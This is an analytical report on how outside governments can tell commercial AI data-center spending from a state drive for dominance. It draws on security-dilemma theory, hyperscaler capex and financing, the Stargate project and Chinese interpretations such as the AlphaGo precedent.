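# Telling commercial AI investment apart from a state drive for dominance

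## Why outsiders struggle to tell commercial AI spending from a state program

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized computer chips, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Fast cabling joins the chips into clusters, so that thousands of them can work on one problem. The chips train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and run the finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Many of the sites belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Alibaba that run very large data centers and rent out or use their computing power. Other developers build sites for AI companies to rent, and governments pay for some sites of their own. This whole wave of construction, including the chips and power supply, is called the build-out.

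Companies pay for most AI data centers, but a foreign government may still suspect that a state is behind them. An official in Beijing or Washington who sees a rival country's companies build one enormous site after another has to judge whether this is ordinary business or preparation for a bid for dominance. The worst case is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Inspecting the sites more closely does not settle the question, partly because the same chips can serve commercial or state purposes and partly because the state might later take control of them.

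### One cluster, many customers

An AI chip mostly multiplies very large tables of numbers, and it does the same arithmetic for every customer. A cluster that ranks advertisements in the morning could sort satellite photographs for an intelligence agency at night. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of computing power set aside for climate modeling, which could equally support simulations for military planning. The models trained in a data center are just as adaptable. One that answers customer complaints can also analyze intelligence reports.

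Weapons design is another military use of advanced computing. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, quotes the US Commerce Department's 2022 grounds for restricting chip exports to China. The department wrote that the Chinese military used supercomputers to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. This is one government's accusation against another, and supercomputers differ somewhat from AI clusters, but the two are similar enough to explain why outsiders worry about AI clusters too.

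Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, does see one difference between military and commercial use. Field equipment needs to be rugged and secure more than fast, so he expects armed forces to run their systems on older types of chip even after they adopt large AI models. He makes exceptions for processing surveillance data and for military research, but these weaken the distinction because they are the kind of work an armed force would send to a big data center. He also expects most inference to stay in data centers, since portable devices lack the space and power for it. An army that uses a very large model will therefore probably run it in a data center much like those that serve everyone else.

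### The security dilemma

The official's predicament is much older than computing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave what became the standard account of it. Because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, each state looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state is an aggressor. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

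A railway is the closest of Jervis's examples to the build-out. A 1903 British army memorandum considered whether to lay track to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might do the same. It counted a railway there as a considerable defensive advantage for Britain if only Britain built one, and a considerable offensive advantage for Russia if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still much better than being the only side without a railway. The memorandum therefore favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building.

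Leaders make the security dilemma worse when they assume that their good intentions are obvious. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, agreed before a Senate committee that only a country with aggressive plans had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any country that objected to the treaty must have had aggressive plans. Jervis takes the opposite mistake seriously too. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, so they treated an aggressor as merely insecure. Anyone who advises a government to relax about a rival's data centers risks making the same mistake.

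Jervis also writes that new transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain them. Data centers have customers and earn revenue, so by this test a commercial build-out should frighten a rival much less than a string of government laboratories would. This is probably the best single argument for believing what the owners say about private AI spending. Whether it is good enough depends on how well outsiders can see what happens inside the data centers, and on what they think could happen there later.

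### Distinguishability and integration

Jervis mainly asked whether one could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Hickey objects that observers of a computing cluster first have to find out whether it is military at all.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe every technology that has both civilian and military uses along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used in both the military and the civilian economy.

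Their contrast between missile silos and biotechnology illustrates the first dimension, distinguishability. In the 1970s American and Soviet space rockets stood on open launch pads, while the military missiles that used the same technology sat underground in silos at isolated ranges, so a satellite photograph could tell them apart. In biotechnology some of the lethal agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses, so there is nothing comparable to photograph. Distinguishability can also change over time. In 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles still shared boosters and launch sites, a proposed missile freeze failed because the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of facility and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and American negotiators stopped asking for those inspections.

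Integration creates a different problem by making inspection reveal too much. Foreigners let into a shipyard to count battleships also see every other vessel there. Inspecting a technology with only a few uses, such as nuclear power, reveals much less. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies on the two dimensions and compared the results with the record of arms control.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
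|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that states checked mostly from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner of their map the dead zone, and they expect AI to fall in it. Placing data centers there too would be an extrapolation. Their forecast concerns AI systems and the code inside them, which are much easier to hide than a warehouse with its own substation. Their survey also leaves out components and means of production, so it would not have included data centers.

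The extrapolation holds up fairly well against the four factors that, on their account, make a technology's purpose easy or hard to judge. The first is physical appearance, and a data center is conspicuous but looks the same whoever the customer is. The second, the path of development, is also the same because commercial and military buyers can use the same chips. The third, patterns of deployment, helps a little, since a cluster inside an army base suggests military use in a way that one outside a provincial city does not. The last is how quickly a civilian asset can be converted to military use. A shipyard takes months or years to convert, whereas a data center can keep its chips and needs new software, a new customer and perhaps stricter security for secret work.

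According to Hickey, an outsider has to find the computing power, establish that it is being used for large AI models, tell training from inference, and only then decide whether the purpose is civilian or military. Heat, water use and power consumption help with the early steps but not with the last. He rates computing power "Low/Medium" on distinguishability, above data and algorithms but well below military hardware.

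Even identifying a large AI site is harder than its size suggests. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s (a chip from the American designer Nvidia) draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The paper cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that, though the estimate probably misses many Chinese ones. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, so a heavy load on the grid does not by itself reveal an AI cluster. The constant exchange of updates between chips would reveal a training run, but it stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders cannot see it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images could help find concealed sites, but adds that developers are getting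 better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes the search harder.

Outsiders can see large AI data centers but not the workloads running inside them. Civilian use of AI is already widespread, but the extent of military use is much less certain, because armed forces do not publish their computing bills and cloud companies' customers expect confidentiality. Inspections could breach that confidentiality, since an inspector looking for one military workload could also see the secrets of other customers in the same data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that placing AI data centers inside military installations would make inspection even harder, because visitors might learn things about the base.

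### The country behind the building

Technical features alone don't determine how threatening a project looks, because two countries with the same capability can cause different levels of alarm. Kot gives the example of Taiwan, which has long dominated the production of advanced chips without troubling Washington nearly as much as China's technological rise has over the past decade.

He concludes that outsiders judge the country as well as the technology. He uses "country-level distinguishability" to mean how easily outsiders can tell business from state, and civilian from military industry, in a given country. The first component, state-business relations, is how far private interests are subordinate to the state's objectives. In some economies, shareholders choose a company's managers and investors supply its money. In others, state banks provide cheap credit, officials have a say in appointments,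 and the government may hold a "golden share", a stake that carries a veto. The second component, civil-military integration, is how far a country's civilian and defense industries depend on each other. Signs of it include a national strategy for joining the two and frequent military purchases of commercially developed technology. (Kot uses "integration" to describe a country, whereas Vaynman and Volpe use it to describe a technology.) The weaker either separation is, the more reason a foreign government has to assume that the military will use a private company's chips.

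The Taiwan example does not quite show that company ownership explains American calm, because Taiwan is a partner of the United States and friendship alone would explain it. Jervis had already noted that a state may welcome an increase in another's power when it sees the other as a potential ally, as Britain and France did with each other's arms after Hitler's rise. The comparison does show that chips alone do not determine whether the United States sees a threat. For the larger claim about ownership, Kot relies on a case study of American export controls against China.

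Kot acknowledges that his study covers only one case and examines how Americans saw China, not how the Chinese saw America. He also allows that these American worries may stem partly from America's image of itself as the free world's leader. A Chinese analyst who applied the concept's second component to the United States would find reason to worry too. Kot cites scholarship that finds the American techno-security state larger and more mature than China's, with public and private institutions more deeply mixed, and he notes that American AI companies that once turned down defense work have increasingly embraced it.

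### Motive and availability

Outsiders often confuse why someone built a data center with who could use it later. Evidence about the builder's motive can be very good. Published accounts, impatient shareholders and a list of paying customers may convince even a skeptical foreign analyst that a company built the site for profit. But the analyst may still be just as worried, because the state might take the site over, rent it, or become its largest customer.

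Jervis's reassuring remark about transport links leaves a gap. If something has commercial value, outsiders can't conclude that its builder must have wanted it for war, but it still exists and could be used for war. This matters because, as Jervis says elsewhere in the article, even leaders committed to the existing order cannot bind their successors, and minds and circumstances change. Scholars of nuclear weapons have the same worry about latency, a country's capacity to build a bomb at short notice whatever its present plans.

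But availability alone is weak evidence of a threat, because almost anything an economy produces could help an army. Kot recalls the Declaration of London of 1909, which tried to sort wartime cargo into goods only for war, goods for either purpose, and goods unlikely to serve a war at all. Governments dropped the distinctions as soon as each world war broke out, on the theory that any resource an enemy gained through trade would free another for the front. A government that reasoned this way in peacetime would see every steel mill as a threat. Hickey, by contrast, describes the inputs to AI models as the hardest to classify but also the least militarily threatening. Before a computing cluster can contribute to a weapon, somebody has to train a model, adapt it to a military task and connect it to equipment that works. How alarming a commercial data center is therefore depends on how short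 those steps are and how firmly the state could direct them, which varies by country and project.

None of these works provides a ready test for comparing projects. This report compares the cases below using four questions, a working method that is not established in the literature.

- **Who decides on the investment?** A board that can cancel a project is in a different position from one that carries out a ministry's plan.
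- **Who pays?** Tax breaks, state loans and guaranteed purchases all count, so the answer is often a mixture.
- **Can the state use the result?** It may have a contract, an ownership stake or a law that lets it demand service.
- **Can the state stop it?** Legal power to halt construction is one thing, and the will to use it against a profitable industry is another.

The first two mostly concern motive, and the third availability. The last, whether a government can stop its companies, is unusual because either answer causes trouble. If it cannot stop them, it can truthfully disown what they build, but it has no restraint to offer a rival. If it can, it is able to offer restraint, but a rival will hold it responsible for every site it allows.

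A government can declare that its country's data centers are private business. Such a declaration is cheap talk, a statement that places no burden on the speaker. It is weak evidence of intent because a government with a hidden military program would say the same. A costly signal is an act that informs a rival about intentions because an actor with other intentions would find it too burdensome. Such signals are hard to design for data centers because a government would have to reveal the workloads that its companies and armed forces most want to keep private.

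## Capital spending by the large American technology companies

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the American build-out. They record most of it as capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' combined plans for the year at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The total has barely moved since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what the companies have told investors they will spend.

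| Planned capex for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect considerably higher spending in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1,163 billion that year.

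If a government had announced sums like these, other governments would call it a mobilization. This money comes from listed companies, which have to publish accounts every three months and answer analysts' questions about them, so a foreign analyst can follow the spending in some detail.

### How Alphabet decides and pays

At a large company, managers normally draw up a capital budget and the board of directors approves it. Outsiders see little of that stage. In its report for April to June, Alphabet (2026) describes the board declaring dividends and authorizing purchases of the company's own shares. Executives announce planned investment as a range on the earnings call, the conference call that follows each set of results. Alphabet's two founders hold shares with extra votes that give them roughly half the total, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so ordinary shareholders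 can't easily vote a spending plan down and mostly have to sell their shares if they object.

Alphabet justifies its capital spending mainly by pointing to customer contracts. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, reports a backlog of contracts that customers have signed but Google has not yet fulfilled. The backlog nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 to over $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and had reached $560.8 billion by the end of September. About 35% of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. The other 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to last six years, so most of the spending has to earn its return fairly soon.

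Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. In the third quarter they produced $42.3 billion, while capital spending was $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). That left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row. Analysts cited in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) expect it to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

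Investors are making up the shortfall. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion in the first half of 2026. In June it also raised $49.6 billion by selling shares and preferred stock, including $10 billion of shares to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. The filing lists AI infrastructure among the intended uses. Alphabet then issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. It did not urgently need the money, since it ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, though $75.2 billion of that was SpaceX stock that it could not freely sell.

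Much of the future spending is already under contract. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet's October filing shows $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, up from $707.0 billion at the end of June. Most of the June figure was for long-term supplies of parts for technical infrastructure. The energy contracts generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it, and some run until 2054.

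When Alphabet published these results in late October, its shares fell by about 13%, wiping out roughly half a trillion dollars of market value.

### Does the spending behave like a business?

Spending for profit should follow expected revenue, respond to the cost of capital and shrink when returns disappoint. A state program can run at a loss for as long as the treasury or a state bank covers it.

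Revenue growth fits the commercial reading, because the companies are adding capacity where customers are paying for it. Google Cloud's sales rose 103% in the year to the third quarter and its operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, while Alphabet's capital spending a little more than doubled. Sales at Amazon's cloud division grew 39%. Sales at Microsoft's grew 48%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

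The backlog is weaker evidence than it looks, though. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* reports that more than a third of the backlog's third-quarter growth came from a single $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, which Alphabet set up with the investment firm Blackstone and partly owns. Alphabet has promised up to $10 billion in guarantees for Crux. It also holds a large stake in a private company that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic buys computing power from Google. Alphabet may also have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of AI chip systems from customers who return them. So Alphabet is helping to finance some of the demand for its own products. That makes the backlog a less reliable guide to future profit, but it isn't a sign of state direction. Telecom equipment makers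 lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and that ended in an ordinary commercial bust.

Meta is a harder case because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. Its plans rest more on a forecast, which a skeptic could reasonably call hope. Its managers told investors in October that its AI model, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, and that they expect it to become profitable as costs fall more than tenfold over the next year and new sources of revenue grow.

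The companies have hardly been tested by the cost of capital yet, but there are signs that they care about it. Alphabet borrowed in six currencies in the first half of 2026, paying an average of 4.80% on dollar notes, 2.65% in yen and 1.06% in Swiss francs. It seems to have been looking for lower rates, though exchange-rate risk can offset some of the saving. Shareholders are also feeling the cost. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish tally, compares the four companies' capex with the cash from their operations. The cash exceeded capex by $144.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and by $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back shares in the earlier period and nothing in the later one.

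Borrowing still costs these companies little relative to their profits. Alphabet's interest bill for the second quarter was about $1.3 billion, five times what it had been a year earlier but only 3% of operating profit. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months.

Meta plans to raise another $95 billion with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which would be helping a customer pay them. Nobody knows how far the large technology companies would cut their capital spending if lenders demanded much more in return.

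The last part of the test is how companies respond when returns disappoint, and so far they have changed their spending plans little. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October reports. Only Microsoft lowered its plan for the year, by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion for the quarter, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan".

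This seems to count against the commercial reading, but it is too early to say that reading has failed. Managers had only days to respond, and signed commitments would slow any company that wanted to cut back. The disappointment was also mostly about cash flow and slowing advertising growth, while the cloud divisions, where much of the new capacity goes, did very well. A year or more of shrinking cloud orders and expensive credit with no cut in construction would be much stronger evidence against the commercial reading.

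### Spending ahead of returns

Even that would not prove that a state was in charge, because rivalry between companies can have the same effect. A company that fears losing the whole market to a competitor may build well before customers appear. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary in Chinese of Alphabet's July earnings call, managers give the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) first claim on computing power, ahead of Search, YouTube and cloud customers. The reasoning resembles that in the British railway memorandum Jervis described.

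This evidence is only partly reassuring for a foreign government. It suggests that the companies are competing with one another rather than carrying out a ministry's plan, but also that at least one of them puts a very powerful technology ahead of this year's sales. Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" on Amazon's or Alphabet's October earnings call, but these calls are for investors, so the omission is weak evidence about either company's ambitions.

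### Public money beside private money

American governments do support this spending. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it, rather than over six tax years as under the ordinary schedule. At the federal rate of 21%, a profitable company saves $21 of tax on every $100 of servers either way, but the act lets it get about $17 of that saving earlier. This is much like an interest-free loan, and at an interest rate of 5% it is worth a little under $2.

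State governments may give more. Many exempt data center equipment from sales tax, which at a 6% rate saves the company $6 on the same $100. Together the two benefits come to less than a tenth of the price. These are rough calculations that leave out local property tax deals, but a company that gets both benefits still has to cover most of the price itself.

Permits and land are harder to price. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for private projects, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, both part of the American nuclear weapons complex. The financial value may be modest, since the main benefit is time saved, but the choice of location could matter far more to a foreign analyst.

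Government contracts look small next to the companies' capital spending, at least where the contracts are public. The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, has a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028. That is about 4% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Intelligence agencies disclose much less about what they buy.

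### What the accounts can tell a rival

The financial record is good evidence of who decides and who pays, and better evidence than a government's word. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, and lenders and shareholders could lose money if the figures are false. A foreign analyst can also check one company's purchases against another's sales. A secret state program large enough to explain Alphabet's capex would have to pay the company tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Alphabet could plausibly hide that income only in Google Cloud, whose entire third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion. The simpler explanation is that Alphabet is building to serve customers and keep up with competitors.

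The accounts are far less useful for judging what the state might do with the computing power. Alphabet divides its revenue by product and by region, and neither breakdown separates government customers from private ones. If an agency spent $1 billion a year with Google Cloud without announcing it, that would be less than 1% of the division's revenue at its current rate, too little for an outsider to notice. But at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, it would keep about 45,000 H100s running all year.

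Today's accounts also cannot rule out a later shift from commercial customers to a government. If commercial demand falls short, the companies will have chips and buildings they have already paid for and a strong reason to rent them out cheaply. A government could be one of the few customers large enough to rent them.

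## Stargate in the United States and how it was read in China

Alphabet and Amazon announce their spending plans to investors, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its biggest plan at the White House. On January 21, 2025, the first full day of his second term, President Trump introduced Stargate, a new company that would spend $500 billion on American data centers for OpenAI. Stargate was a privately funded joint venture, according to GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, but foreign governments heard about it from the president, who named China as a competitor in the same speech.

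### What the partners and the president promised

OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank said in a joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), that the new company "intends to invest" the $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle, an American software and cloud company, and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates and chaired by the country's national security adviser. The only state among the named investors was therefore a foreign one. OpenAI later also gave the Stargate name to a campus in Abu Dhabi.

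Trump offered the companies help rather than money. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, he said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and make it easy for them to generate electricity at their own sites. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. He also said such investment would normally have gone to other countries, particularly China.

The executives gave Trump much of the credit. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told Trump the project would be impossible without him. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, said the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election. But Ellison also said that data centers in Texas were already under construction. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote that these were probably Oracle's project in Abilene, which Oracle leases from the developer Crusoe. Crusoe had started building there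 in June 2024, five months before the election.

Executives have good reason to flatter a president who can speed up their permits. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) similarly describes OpenAI as taking full advantage of a political publicity frenzy. But an official in Beijing who watched company heads tell the president that their investment depended on him could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion.

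At the same event, Trump also suggested that whoever bought TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, should give half of it to the United States in return for a permit. Ellison said that sounded like a good deal. The exchange was not about Stargate, but it is relevant to judging how independent American companies are of their government.

### How much of Stargate exists

The $500 billion was a statement of intent. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites and said their plans now came to nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and over $400 billion of investment within three years. By the end of that year they expected to have agreements, rather than finished buildings, for the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts.

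The partners had secured much less money than they had pledged. SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Right after the announcement, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied it. By May 2025 Crusoe and its financial partners had raised about $15 billion for Abilene, or 3% of the announced $500 billion, though Oracle was buying the chips separately.

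OpenAI has also signed a contract to buy more than $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, but Oracle will collect the money only if OpenAI can find it. A separate dispute arose later in 2025 over whether the federal government should back such debts.

Working capacity was smaller still. At the White House, Ellison said 10 buildings were under way at Abilene and that there would eventually be 20. Crusoe's plan that spring was for eight, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The first two were running by the end of September 2025. Together they were designed for roughly 200 megawatts, about 2% of the 10 gigawatts the partners had promised. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the campus beyond 1.2 gigawatts after long talks over financing.

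State programs also run late, so the slow start is little evidence of who is in charge. Dropping an expansion over financing is better evidence that Stargate is a business, since a government that badly wanted the capacity could have covered the shortfall. A foreign analyst also shouldn't treat a White House pledge as a construction schedule. In July 2017 Trump announced at the White House that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn would spend $10 billion on a factory in Wisconsin, and by 2021 Foxconn had cut the plan to $672 million.

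### The language of dominance

Two days after the Stargate event, Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order revoked earlier AI rules and called for an action plan, but did not require anyone to build data centers. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The Signal's *The jagged frontier* quotes the plan as describing a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

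American officials may mean something fairly ordinary by "dominance". The same administration talks about "energy dominance" when it wants more drilling and gas exports, and much of the AI plan is about selling American chips and models abroad. But a translator working into Chinese has to choose between *zhudao diwei*, a leading position, and *baquan*, hegemony, the word Chinese officials use to condemn American power. Whichever term the translator chooses, the order gives national security as one reason for wanting dominance.

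Stargate's partners used similar language. OpenAI and SoftBank promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". According to Fortune (2025), Son told the White House audience that artificial general intelligence was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow. Someone who already feared a decisive strategic advantage would have found that whole idea in these statements, and would have seen the president standing beside the people who made them. Reuters' *Trump announces private-sector $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure* (2025) combined the commercial and strategic meanings in its opening sentence, which describes a private investment aimed at outpacing rival nations.

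But companies can have commercial reasons for talking this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and AI companies use national security language to push for lighter regulation. One of its examples is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company that wants permits, electricity and fewer rules is likely to describe its data centers as a national asset whether or not the government directs it.

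The company's patriotic statements are also cheap talk, but they come from a profit-seeking business that gains by sounding like part of a national campaign. They are therefore weak evidence that the state is in charge. A rival may still take them seriously, because ignoring a real threat could harm it far more than overreacting to a sales pitch.

The U.S. government could also make use of Stargate without directing it. OpenAI was to have exclusive use of the data centers, so the government would need an agreement only with OpenAI to benefit from them. The government already does business with the company. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, though that is tiny beside the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

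### Scholars, officials and executives in China

Chinese commentators often treat Stargate as one part of a wider American AI boom, and they disagree about what is driving the boom. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States or say whether the countries or the companies were in control. China's foreign ministry released its own plan for global AI governance the same day, so his warning also presented China as the more generous partner for poorer countries.

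Di Dongsheng, who teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often exchanges views with officials, thinks the boom is a bubble. In his essay *China's AI Strategy*, published in September 2025 and since translated into English, he compares it to the dot-com boom of 1999. Apart from Nvidia, he writes, most well-known AI companies show little prospect of making a profit from AI. He expects the mania to peak and collapse during China's next five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, and advises investors to start moving into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

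Di also thinks the bubble has "substantial political support". In his account, right-wing technology investors such as Peter Thiel became the Trump administration's main financiers and supplied many of its senior officials, and now use the president's backing against Wall Street. This ties business closely to the state, but the investors seem to have captured the government rather than the other way round.

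Yet Di does see a national strategy in the technology. He writes that Americans hope to beat China by reaching the "singularity" first, the point at which AI would surpass human experts and speed up its own development. He compares the result to a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilization crushing a less advanced one. This idea is very close to that of a decisive strategic advantage. Di isn't especially frightened by it, because he suspects that the singularity may never arrive. He recommends that China use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread its own AI abroad while the Americans pursue the singularity.

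Cai Cuihong, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes American AI as closer to a business with political ties. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, she names large technology companies, venture capital and research institutions as its joint drivers, but not the federal government. She describes relations between Washington and Silicon Valley as "mutual dependence and mutual constraint". The government needs the companies' models, chips and staff, while they need its permits, contracts and export licenses.

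Cai also says that government departments have different priorities and that the companies disagree over selling chips to China, which doesn't sound like a single state plan. But she finds that almost everyone involved regards China as America's main state competitor in AI, and she interprets the 2025 action plan as an attempt to get the whole world using American hardware, models and standards. So a Chinese expert can accept that companies run the American build-out and still think the government wants to use it against China.

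Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, came closest to discussing Stargate. At an investment conference in Hong Kong in March 2025, he said he was astounded by the American figures, mentioning $500 billion, and thought people were investing ahead of demand. He saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble". Tsai treated the project as a business, and perhaps a bad one. He was hardly a neutral judge, since Alibaba competes with American cloud providers and had just announced its own large investment plan.

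None of these three says Washington gives the companies orders, though Di and Cai both think the government has strategic aims. They were speaking to readers and investors, and military planners may judge the same facts differently.

### The AlphaGo precedent

The most direct evidence on Chinese military thinking about private American AI concerns the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Alphabet had owned since 2014, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, later compared the effect in China to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) quotes his remark that the match "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community".

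In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A critic might object that companies, not the government, are building the technology. They answer in part that rivals may believe the two are closely linked even if they aren't. They use AlphaGo as an example and quote a finding that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

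The finding comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a Columbia University doctoral dissertation in political science published in March 2025. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and asked whether AlphaGo had led the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to publish more about AI. He found a significant increase. He also studied how the writers interpreted DeepMind, and concluded that the military had treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

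To measure the increase, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event. The researcher builds a weighted combination of data series that the event should not have affected, choosing the weights so that the combination closely matches the series of interest before the event. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. For example, if the combination predicted 100 military AI papers in a given year and the PLA published 160, the estimated effect for that year would be 60 extra papers.

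A simple comparison of the years before and after AlphaGo would have been misleading. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) found remarkably stable exponential growth in both countries' AI publications, so Chinese military papers might well have multiplied anyway. Synthetic control is designed to allow for such trends, but it is less good at separating AlphaGo's effect from that of other AI-specific events around the same time. For example, the Pentagon was already openly describing AI as a way to keep its military lead, and in July 2017 the Chinese government announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

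The increase alone also does not show that the PLA saw DeepMind as an arm of the American state. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA took AlphaGo's victory, along with AI's success at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming. Officers might have drawn the same conclusion from a program made in a neutral country. The evidence that the PLA linked the company to the state therefore comes from Xiao's reading of the texts, which depends more on his judgment than the count does.

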